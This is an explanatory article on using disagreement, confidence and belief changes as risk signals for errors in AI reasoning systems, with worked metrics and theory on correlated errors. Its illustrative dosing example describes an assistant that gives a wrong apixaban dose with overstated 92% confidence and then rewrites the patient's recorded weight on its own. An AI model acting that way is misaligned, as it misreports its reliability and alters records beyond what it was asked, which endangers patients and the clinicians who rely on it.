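# Using disagreement between components as a risk signal in AI reasoning systems

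## The three signals and what it means to track error

An AI reasoning system is a program that works through a problem in steps before it answers, usually built on one or more large language models (programs trained to continue text). Such systems make mistakes, and there is no answer key to check their answers against when they produce them. Designers therefore look for risk signals, which are numbers that the system can compute while it runs and that should rise with the probability of error.

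Most risk signals come from comparing components. A component is any part of a system that produces its own answer, score or stored belief, such as one of several samples from the same model, a different model, a planner, a checker or a memory entry. Designers use disagreement among components, their self-reported confidence, and changes to what the system has stored.

### A dosage question

A doctor asks an AI assistant how much apixaban, a blood thinner, to give an 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The question has an exact right answer. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the drug lists the usual dose as 5 mg twice daily. The dose drops to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients who meet at least two of three criteria: they are 80 or older, weigh 60 kg or less, or have a serum creatinine (a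 blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

The stored patient record lists the woman's weight as 63 kg and her creatinine as 1.1. On those figures, only her age counts toward a lower dose, so 5 mg is right. But a nurse weighed her this morning and recorded 58 kg. Her weight now counts too, so the dose should be 2.5 mg.

The assistant samples its language model three times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Two samples use the stored weight and give 5 mg; one uses the nurse's note and gives 2.5 mg. A second model, from another company, reads the same documents and gives 2.5 mg. The assistant gives the majority answer from its own samples, 5 mg, and reports 92% confidence. It then changes the weight in the record from 63 kg to 58 kg.

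The answer is wrong, and all three signals are present. There is disagreement among the three samples and between the two models. The self-reported confidence is the 92%, and the knowledge update is the rewritten weight.

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six freely available AI models in the summer of 2025 on three antibiotic-dosing cases for patients with failing kidneys. Each investigator also ran every case three times on one of the models. Average agreement with the medical literature was 63%. OpenEvidence, a model sold to clinicians, repeated itself most often (2.25 identical pairs of answers out of a possible 3) and matched the literature most often (94%). A designer would hope for this link between consistency and accuracy, but Claude had the fewest identical pairs (0.25) and still tied for second on accuracy (69%). Claude also acknowledged uncertainty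 in every response, while ChatGPT, at 50% accuracy, never did. Three cases and six models, since replaced by newer ones, can't settle how well any signal works, but they do show that repetition, accuracy and expressed uncertainty don't always go together.

### Why each signal might rise with error

Disagreement is a measured difference between the outputs of two or more components on the same input. For repeated samples, the usual measure is self-consistency, the share of samples that give the most common answer. In the apixaban case, that share is two out of three. Free-text answers first need to be grouped by meaning, which is the idea behind semantic entropy.

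If a question has one right answer, two components that give different answers cannot both be right. Inferring that an answer is correct because components agree requires a further assumption, that wrong answers scatter so that components rarely give the same one. Without the nurse's note, this assumption fails, because all three samples and the second model would read 63 kg and answer 5 mg. Components that accept the same wrong answer are in false agreement, which no measure of disagreement can detect. How often this happens depends on error correlation, the degree to which components go wrong on the same inputs beyond what their error rates alone would produce.

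Self-reported confidence is a model's own statement or score of how likely its answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish a few forms. A model can state its confidence as a number, or it can hedge or refuse. A designer can also compute a score from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (word fragments) of its answer, by multiplying them and taking the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, so that long answers don't look doubtful just because they are long. These forms are not interchangeable, since a model may have reliable token probabilities and unreliable stated confidence, or the reverse.

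The hope is that a model carries some usable information about how reliable its answer is. There is some evidence for this, though it is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to predict their success before starting a task and found them systematically overconfident, yet better than chance at telling the tasks they could do from the ones they couldn't.

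A knowledge update is a change to what a system has stored. Its size can be measured as the change in a stored value, the change in the probability attached to a belief, or the surprise of the new evidence. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the system gave an observation before making it. If the system had given a 5% chance to the woman weighing 60 kg or less at her next visit, the nurse's note has a surprise of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. An observation given a 95% chance would have a surprise of about 0.05.

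A large surprise means that the stored belief conflicts with the new evidence, so answers based on that belief are suspect. Unlike the other two signals, though, surprise can accompany either a rise or a fall in the risk of error. The update to 58 kg is a correction, so it casts doubt on the answer just given but makes the next one safer. If the nurse had misread the scales, the same update would have introduced an error.

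*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying the size of a change in belief to the strength of its evidence. A component proposes a change, the system verifies it against document identifiers, sender, timestamps and signatures, and a commit step then accepts it, shrinks it, holds it for checking or rejects it. Strong verified evidence may still overturn an earlier conclusion. On this view, a large change is worrying mainly when the evidence for it is weak.

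Some measures of belief change can't serve as risk signals because computing them requires the correct answer. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of how models revise conclusions as facts arrive, subtracts a model's initial confidence in the correct answer from its confidence in that answer after each update. A running system has no answer key, so it can only use the change in confidence in whatever answer it currently prefers.

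### Probability of error and cost of error

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A risk signal is meant to estimate something narrower, the probability that an output is wrong. It doesn't measure how severe the resulting harm would be, or whether someone, such as a pharmacist, would catch the error first.

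Ranking cases by probability of error can give the opposite order from ranking them by expected harm. Say an assistant has a 5% chance of being wrong about the apixaban dose and a 40% chance of being wrong about whether the tablets can be crushed. If a dosing error does 100 units of harm and a crushing error does 1, the expected harms are 5 and 0.4. The doctor should then see the dosing question first, although sorting by probability would put the crushing question first. Calculating expected harm also requires a calibrated signal, meaning that answers given a 5% chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time, while sorting by probability only requires the signal to put cases in the right order.

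### Scoring three signals on ten answers

Calibration is the match between a stated probability and the observed frequency of being right. Among answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks wrong outputs above right ones (or, for a confidence score, right above wrong). A signal can have either property without the other, as a small table shows.

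The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. An assistant has answered ten dosage questions, six of them correctly, and question 8 is the apixaban case. "Agreement" is the share of four answers (three samples and one answer from the second model) that match the assistant's final answer. "Stated" is the assistant's reported confidence. "Constant" is a score of 0.60 for every question.

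| Answer | Right? | Agreement | Stated | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | yes | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | yes | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 6 | yes | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 7 | no | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 8 | no | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 9 | no | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 10 | no | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

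**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = P(score of right answer > score of wrong answer) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

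Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Stated confidence is higher for the right answer in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. The constant ties on every pair and gets 0.5, which is chance. Agreement scores 18.5 points out of 24, or 0.77. It loses most of the missing points on pairs that include answer 7, where all four components gave the same wrong dose.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

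ECE = Σ (share of all answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

With five equal bins from 0 to 1, every stated confidence falls in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.945 and accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.345. Agreement has an ECE of 0.225. The constant is always 0.60, which matches the 60% accuracy, so it gets a perfect ECE of 0. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the same constant to make the point that calibration doesn't imply discrimination. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With two bins split at 0.5, the ECE for agreement falls from 0.225 to 0.125 on the same data.

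The **Brier score** is the mean squared distance between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Agreement scores 0.194, the constant 0.240 and stated confidence 0.336. The score mixes the two properties, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a decomposition that separates them. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for telling easy cases from hard ones, plus a fixed term for the base rate. For agreement, that is 0.052 − 0.098 + 0.240. Stated confidence has the largest reward possible here, 0.240, but its miscalibration penalty is 0.336.

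The **risk–coverage curve** shows how the error rate changes as the system keeps only its more confident answers. For each threshold t, coverage is the share of answers that score at least t, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With stated confidence, the top six answers contain no errors, and adding the other four one at a time raises risk to 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and then 4/10. The agreement curve is odd because risk first falls as coverage rises. Keeping only the unanimous answers gives 40% coverage and 25% risk, while relaxing the threshold to 0.75 gives 60% coverage and 17% risk. Answer 7 is wrong but unanimous, so any agreement threshold that removes it also removes every other answer.

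| Measure | Agreement | Stated | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ECE, five bins (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.345 | 0.000 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.194 | 0.336 | 0.240 |
| Error rate at 60% coverage | 17% | 0% | 40% |

Each signal does best on at least one measure, so an evaluation that reports only one measure can make almost any of them look best. The constant's 40% assumes that six answers are chosen at random, because a constant can't rank them.

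The perfect-but-miscalibrated signal is an exaggerated example, but a milder version exists. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that, across several model families, model confidence separated correct from incorrect answers well but had high expected calibration error (ECE). Confidence was near zero where accuracy was low, then jumped to near one past a certain accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or ranking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score. They regard AUROC as less useful for deployment because it depends only on the ranking, so adding 0.1 to every confidence score doesn't change it. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for the same reason. Stated confidence is often on the wrong scale, and self-consistency comes in coarse steps (with three samples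 it can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1), so a measure that doesn't depend on scale compares them more fairly.

Whether a signal needs to give accurate probabilities or only rank answers by risk depends largely on its use. A doctor who has time to review the four most doubtful answers a day needs only a ranking. A system that weighs error against cost needs probabilities. Inaccurate probabilities are easier to fix than a missing ranking. Given enough past answers with known outcomes, a designer can relabel stated confidence so that 0.94 and above means "almost certainly right" and anything lower means "almost certainly wrong". Relabelling can't produce a ranking from a constant score, because every answer would still have the same value.

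That makes poor discrimination the more serious problem, and real signals discriminate poorly. Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC values for factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate. To cut the error rate to 5%, they had to discard 52% of the model's correct answers. The share of correct answers discarded was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

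### Where the idea came from

Engineers used disagreement as an alarm long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Two versions that disagree have no majority, but the system can still stop when this happens. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. On Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs gave different results.

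The reliability case for multi-version programming assumed that versions fail independently. If each version fails with probability p and failures are independent, all N versions fail together with probability pᴺ, which shrinks quickly as N grows. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

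If the 27 programs failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would follow from their individual failure rates pᵢ. The probability that no program fails on a given input would be P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇), the probability that exactly one fails would be P₁ = Σ pᵢP₀/(1 − pᵢ), and the probability that two or more fail would be 1 − P₀ − P₁. The calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives about 127 joint failures over a million inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

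Twenty-three of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, but different programmers made mistakes in the same parts of the problem. More than one student, checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees and forgot that it could be 180. The count overstates false agreement somewhat, because a program was counted as failing if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input with different wrong outputs, which a comparison would have caught.

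AI-written programs also tend to fail together. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents and found 429 joint failures, when 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Using tools from different vendors helped less than one might expect. Of 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them.

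Majority voting still helped, reducing average failures per million from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. That average overstates the benefit a little, because one bad program produced 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures and any two sound programs would outvote it. At the 95th percentile, failures per million barely fell, from 429 for single programs to 419 for groups of three. Voting corrected errors made by one program in a group but not errors that the programs shared.

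In machine learning, *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) uses disagreement to choose which example a learner should have labelled next. The method trains an even number of "students" on the same data, each drawn at random from all the rules that fit that data, and picks an input that splits the students evenly. With a large committee, each label rules out half of the remaining candidate rules, which is one bit of information. In the simple problems analysed, error fell exponentially with the number of labels, whereas with random examples it fell more slowly, as a power law.

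In that setting the committee's vote is also a calibrated probability, because the true rule is equally likely to be any of the candidates. If 30% of a large committee predicts "positive", the answer is positive 30% of the time. This calibration isn't guaranteed for samples from a language model, because the right dose for the woman in the example is not a random draw from the model's answers.

Neural network ensembles, groups of networks trained for the same task, brought the idea into modern AI. They were usually used to improve accuracy by averaging, but *Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) used disagreement between two image classifiers simply as an alarm. The networks disagreed on 23% of the images in a standard test set. If a person corrected every error in those images, the error rate would fall from the main network's 25.2% to 10.7%, compared with 19.3% if the person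 checked the same number of random images. These figures imply that the main network was wrong on 62% of the images where the two disagreed and about 14% of those where they agreed. Disagreement tracked error well, but more than two-fifths of the main network's errors went unflagged because both networks gave the same wrong answer.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical results show what must follow from stated assumptions. For example, Knight and Leveson's formula gives about 127 joint failures from the failure rates if failures are independent. The formula was correct, but a million test runs showed that the independence assumption was false. Any theorem about disagreement could likewise rest on a false assumption.

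Benchmark audits run components on questions with an answer key and compute scores like those in the table above. They can show that a signal ranks errors well on those questions, for those models. An audit built from exam questions provides little evidence of how well the signal works when a patient's recorded weight is out of date, because exam questions don't include outdated records.

Many systems now act over dozens of steps, and logs of their runs show when a signal rises, which a question-and-answer audit does not. A signal that rises only after a prescription has gone to the pharmacy isn't much use, however good its AUROC. Logs are weak evidence about causes, though, because hard tasks produce more disagreement, longer runs and more failures at once, and a log can't easily show which of these the signal reflects.

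Researchers use controlled experiments to test whether an error causes a signal to change. They might put a false body weight in half of a set of patient records, leave the other half unchanged, and compare each signal between the two halves. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the false weight. This method is limited because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Data from systems in use include natural errors, real consequences and the behaviour of the people who receive the alarms. They usually don't show whether the answers that nobody checked were correct. If doctors review only the answers on which the models disagreed, a wrong dose that every model accepted is logged as a success.

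## What mathematics says disagreement can reveal

Because incompatible answers can't both be right, each disagreement between two components accounts for at least one error. Over many questions, the disagreement rate d therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, p₁ + p₂. Dividing by two gives a floor for the average error rate:

(p₁ + p₂)/2 ≥ d/2

If two models disagree on 20% of dosage questions, their average error rate is at least 10%, and a designer can know this without an answer key. The disagreement rate gives no matching upper bound, because two models that never disagree may both be right every time or both wrong every time. Most of the mathematics in this area concerns what a designer would have to assume to distinguish those two cases.

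### A floor without a ceiling

The same counting works for any number of components. Even if the most common answer is right, every component that gave a different answer is wrong. So for repeated samples, the average error rate per sample is at least 1 minus the average self-consistency. In the apixaban case, two samples gave 5 mg and one gave 2.5 mg, so at least one of the three had to be wrong, and in fact two were.

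The rate at which components disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate, but not for the error rate of the system's final answers. Suppose one model never errs, another errs on 20% of questions, and the system always follows the first. The models disagree on 20% of questions and their average error rate is 10%, but the system makes no mistakes.

Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, derived a slightly higher floor for yes/no questions and models trained independently by the same method. Let eₓ be the probability that a freshly trained model gets input x wrong. Two such models disagree on x when one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2eₓ(1 − eₓ). The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so averaging over inputs gives d ≤ 2e(1 − e), where e is the overall error rate. Solving for e gives

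e ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2

At 18% disagreement, this floor is 10%, compared with 9% from simple counting. The same algebra gives an upper limit of 90%, which is too high to be useful.

The expression 2eₓ(1 − eₓ) also gives the probability that two independent samples from a language model disagree on the same yes/no question. It peaks at eₓ = 0.5 and then falls, so the samples disagree 18% of the time whether the model gets the question wrong one time in ten or nine times in ten. Disagreement rises with error only on questions that the model gets right more often than not.

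The extreme case in *Co-Validation* is a learner that gives the same answer to everything. Its copies never disagree, whatever its error rate. Madani and colleagues suggested also measuring error on the training data and using the larger of that figure and the disagreement rate. This can still fail, because a model could memorize its training data and give a constant answer everywhere else. With the ordinary classifiers they tried, though, disagreement didn't tend to underestimate error by a wide margin.

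*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, two models' verdicts give no useful ceiling on false agreement, where both models accept the same false claim. The paper considers pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", with each model judging each claim separately. If both models accept "smaller" and reject "larger", their verdicts look the same whichever claim is true. The verdicts alone therefore allow every claim that both models accept to be false, except where both models accept both claims in a pair, since one of those must be true. The other must be false, so these double acceptances give a floor on false agreement. The ceiling is the share of pairs on which both models accept a common claim. In tests of model outputs, the median ceiling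 was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while measured false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

### How often both are wrong

To work out how risky an agreed answer is, a designer needs to know how often both components are wrong at once. Let E₁ be 1 when the first component is wrong and 0 when it is right, and define E₂ the same way for the second. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is P(both wrong) − p₁p₂. It also equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations, which are √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

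P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the probability that both components would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the correlation ρ between their errors accounts for the rest of the overlap. Making the components more diverse reduces ρ, but if the more diverse component is also less accurate, p₁p₂ grows and the total overlap may not fall.

Even without knowing ρ, the error rates limit the overlap. These limits are the Fréchet bounds:

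max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two components can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. If their error rates add up to more than 100%, they must both be wrong on some inputs. Gorbett and colleagues point out that components with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong on 0.5% of inputs if their errors are independent and on up to 5% if they aren't, with no change in either component's accuracy.

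The bounds also limit ρ. At error rates of 10% and 5%, ρ can't exceed about 0.69, which it reaches when the better component is wrong only when the weaker one is also wrong. A reported correlation of 0.69 could therefore mean that the weaker component catches none of the better one's errors.

Suppose two components each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both are wrong on the same question is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is d = 0.20 − 2 × P(both wrong).

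| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Disagreement | Error rate among agreed answers | Share of one component's errors that disagreement exposes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 6.0% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The components are equally accurate in every row. When disagreement falls from 18% to 9%, the system's agreed answers become five times as likely to be wrong, though a designer might think the system has improved. Disagreement also doesn't show which component to believe, because the two have the same error rate and each is wrong in half of the cases where they disagree.

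Disagreement can reveal more errors when questions have more than two possible answers, because two wrong components may give different wrong answers. If ρ is 0.5 and two wrong answers match a third of the time, false agreement falls from 5.5% of questions to 1.8%, and the error rate among agreed answers falls from 6.0% to 2.1%. This benefit disappears if every component makes the same mistake, as in the apixaban case without the nurse's note.

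A designer without an answer key can see only the disagreement column of the table. To turn it into an error rate, the designer must make an assumption about how errors overlap. Researchers have mostly assumed either that errors are independent or that the components' votes are calibrated.

### Estimating error rates by assuming independence

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records when observers may record different answers and nobody knows the patient's true response. It uses expectation–maximization (EM), which starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps until the estimates settle. The first step estimates how often each observer departs from the current answers. The second recomputes the probable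 true answers, giving more weight to the observers who look reliable.

For three components and yes/no questions, simple algebra does the job. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the probability that components i and j agree, which is the probability that both are right or both are wrong:

aᵢⱼ = 1 − pᵢ − pⱼ + 2 × P(both wrong)

If errors are independent, P(both wrong) is pᵢpⱼ, and the equation rearranges to

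2aᵢⱼ − 1 = (1 − 2pᵢ)(1 − 2pⱼ)

Three components give three such equations with three unknown error rates, and the solution for the first is

1 − 2p₁ = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1)]

Suppose components 1 and 2 agree on 82% of questions, and component 3 agrees with each of them on 74%. The right-hand side is √(0.64 × 0.48/0.48) = 0.8, so p₁ is 10%. The same calculation gives 10% for component 2 and 20% for component 3. The designer has learned all three error rates without seeing any correct answers. The only extra requirement is that every component does better than chance, because replacing each error rate p with 1 − p (here, 90%, 90% and 80%) leaves the agreement rates unchanged.

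Now suppose that all three components err 10% of the time but every pair has an error correlation of 0.5. Each pair agrees on 91% of questions, and the formula gives an error rate of 4.7%, less than half the true rate. At a correlation of 1, the components always agree and the estimate is zero. The method treats all agreement as evidence of accuracy, so shared errors lower its estimate.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) proved in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* that their estimates approach the true accuracies as the number of unlabelled examples grows, but only under the independence assumption. When the assumption fails, a larger sample makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove their bias.

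Independence here means conditional independence. Components should agree a lot, because they are answering the same questions. What the estimators require is that, among questions with a given right answer, one component's mistake says nothing about whether another will also make a mistake. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, write this as

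P(fᵢ = aᵢ, fⱼ = aⱼ | Y) = P(fᵢ = aᵢ | Y) × P(fⱼ = aⱼ | Y)

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the components' answers and Y is the right one. They suggest that it may nearly hold for advisers who haven't talked to each other, or for algorithms built on different principles or fed by separate sources of information. Repeated samples from one language model meet none of those descriptions. Nor do two models that read the same patient record. Questions that are hard for everyone are enough to break the assumption, even if the components never exchange anything.

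Platanios and colleagues tested whether classifiers err independently using the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as cities, fruits and rivers. NELL was a good test case because its designers had tried to make its classifiers do so by giving them different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling (one ending in "burgh" may be a city) or the words around it. Across 15 categories, with about 20,000 labelled phrases in each, the researchers compared how often pairs of classifiers were wrong together with the rate independence predicts. On average, the two rates differed by about eight times the predicted rate. When the researchers estimated error rates by assuming that three of the classifiers erred independently, the estimates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some were impossible.

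Platanios and colleagues therefore tried a weaker assumption. Without independence, N components have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each component and one for each group that might fail together, but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement equations, so infinitely many solutions fit the data. They chose the solution in which errors are as independent as the agreement rates allow. On NELL, with all four classifiers, this cut the average deviation to 0.5 points. In a harder test, classifiers had to identify from a brain scan which passage of a novel someone was reading. The estimates were off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11.0 points with four.

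The NELL result is impressive, but the method still relies on an assumption, even if a weaker one. In the example with three correlated components, independent errors at a rate of 4.7% fit the agreement rates perfectly. The method chooses the least dependent solution, so it again estimates 4.7%, even though the true rate of 10% also fits.

Logical constraints between questions can also reveal errors. A second *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, by Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), uses constraints such as the rule that a thing can belong to at most one of several categories. If the classifiers together put a phrase in two mutually exclusive categories, at least one of them is wrong, even if no two answered the same question differently. This widens what counts as disagreement. On four datasets, the method estimated accuracy to within a few percent of the truth, but it cannot detect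 errors that satisfy every constraint.

There is some direct evidence that shared errors mislead these estimators when the components are language models. Gorbett and colleagues used a Dawid–Skene estimate as an intended upper bound on false agreement, but on a set of film reviews, the measured false agreement exceeded it for most pairs of models.

### When disagreement equals error

Calibration supports a different estimate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture on the same data, changing only random details such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. They measured how often the two networks disagreed on new, unlabelled images. The disagreement rate was close to the error rate, although it could have been anywhere from zero to twice the error rate.

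Networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, had an average error rate of 33.7% and an average disagreement rate of 30.7% when only their starting weights differed. When their training data also differed, the rates were 33.6% and 34.8%. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported in 2020 that the two rates were close for networks trained on separate datasets. This is more surprising for networks trained on the same data, because one would expect them to make mostly the same mistakes and so rarely disagree.

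Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds, on average over training runs, if the ensemble of all networks the training process could produce is class-wise calibrated. Class-wise calibration means that, for any class k and any share q, among the images that a share q of the networks assign to k, a share q belong to k.

The short proof for two classes, 0 and 1, starts with all the images that a fraction q of the networks assign to class 0.

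- Two randomly chosen networks disagree on such an image if one says 0 and the other says 1, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, a share q of these images really belong to class 0, and a share 1 − q of the networks get them wrong. The remaining 1 − q of the images belong to class 1, and a share q of the networks get those wrong. The error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is again 2q(1 − q).

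The two rates match for every q, so they match overall. If 90% of networks say 0, for example, both rates are 18%. The intuition is that under calibration the right label behaves like one more vote from the ensemble, so a network disagrees with the truth as often as it disagrees with another network. (The committee in *Query by Committee* had this property by construction.)

The result covers both separately trained networks and repeated draws from a single model whose probabilities are calibrated, so it is relevant to sampled answers from a language model. If two equally accurate components disagree on 18% of yes/no questions, calibration implies an error rate of 18%, whereas independence implies 10%. For the components in the table, which err 10% of the time, disagreement would equal error if their errors had a correlation of about 0.44. The unlabelled answers alone can't show which assumption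 is right.

The equality also holds only on average. Disagreement was higher than error on many individual images and lower on many others, and the differences cancelled out. An accurate estimate of the overall error rate is useful for deciding whether to deploy a system, but it doesn't show that disagreement identifies which answers are wrong.

If calibration is only approximate, the gap between average disagreement and average error is at most the class-aggregated calibration error, which measures miscalibration across all classes, not just the top prediction. In the CIFAR-10 experiments this limit was 0.04 to 0.10, and the actual gaps were 0.01 to 0.03. The theory doesn't explain why disagreement between a single pair of networks predicts error so well, since an ensemble of only two is badly calibrated (0.42 to 0.46 on the same measure).

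Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Checking whether an ensemble is calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this in their caveats, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new data resemble the training data.

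Kirsch and Gal also explain the disagreement rate more simply. If a model gives class k a probability of p(k), two independent draws from it agree with probability Σ p(k)². They therefore disagree with probability 1 − Σ p(k)², which is the error rate the model would have if its probabilities were correct. On this view, the theorem means that a calibrated model's predicted error matches its actual error, which follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration.

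One of their examples shows how far a model's disagreement rate can be from its error rate. Suppose there are two classes, and class A is right 70% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 20%. Two draws from the model disagree 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 32% of the time. A single draw is right with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%, so the error rate is 62%.

They then tested whether calibration holds on inputs where networks disagree. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source. Every measure of calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. This happened on both test sets, and calibration was worse overall on CINIC-10. So the theorem's condition, calibration, holds less well on the inputs that disagreement is supposed to flag.

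The equality held up better than its explanation in the same experiment, where the error rate rose almost in a straight line with disagreement and the gap between them levelled off. Jiang and colleagues had also found that networks pretrained on a large image collection and then trained on one of four styles (photos, art, cartoons or sketches) roughly satisfied the equality on most other styles, but not when going from photos to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photos. The pattern is real for image classifiers, but no theorem lets a designer predict when it will fail.

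### Why averaging leaves shared bias

When components give numbers rather than categories, the relation between disagreement and error is exact. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, considered an ensemble whose output V̄ is a weighted average of its members' outputs Vᵢ, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. Let f be the true value. Each member's error splits into two parts:

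f − Vᵢ = (f − V̄) + (V̄ − Vᵢ)

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average over members produces a cross term, 2(f − V̄) Σ wᵢ(V̄ − Vᵢ). This is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

(f − V̄)² = Σ wᵢ(f − Vᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ − V̄)²

The ensemble's squared error equals the mean squared error of its members minus their spread. The spread measures disagreement and can be calculated without labels, but calculating the mean member error requires them.

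Suppose three models estimate the weight of a woman who weighs 58 kg, and their estimates are 56, 58 and 60. The members' mean squared error is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67, the spread is also 2.67, and the ensemble's squared error is 0. If they all rely on an old record and instead estimate 61, 63 and 65, the members' mean squared error rises to (9 + 25 + 49)/3 = 27.67. Their average is now 5 kg too high, which gives the ensemble a squared error of 25, but the spread is still 2.67.

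The spread can't exceed the mean member error, so high disagreement guarantees that members are inaccurate on average. This is the numerical counterpart of the floor for categories. Krogh and Vedelsby note that low spread doesn't guarantee low error, and that strongly biased ensembles tend to have little spread because their members have learned much the same function. For a given mean member error, more spread makes the average more accurate, so they recommend making networks disagree.

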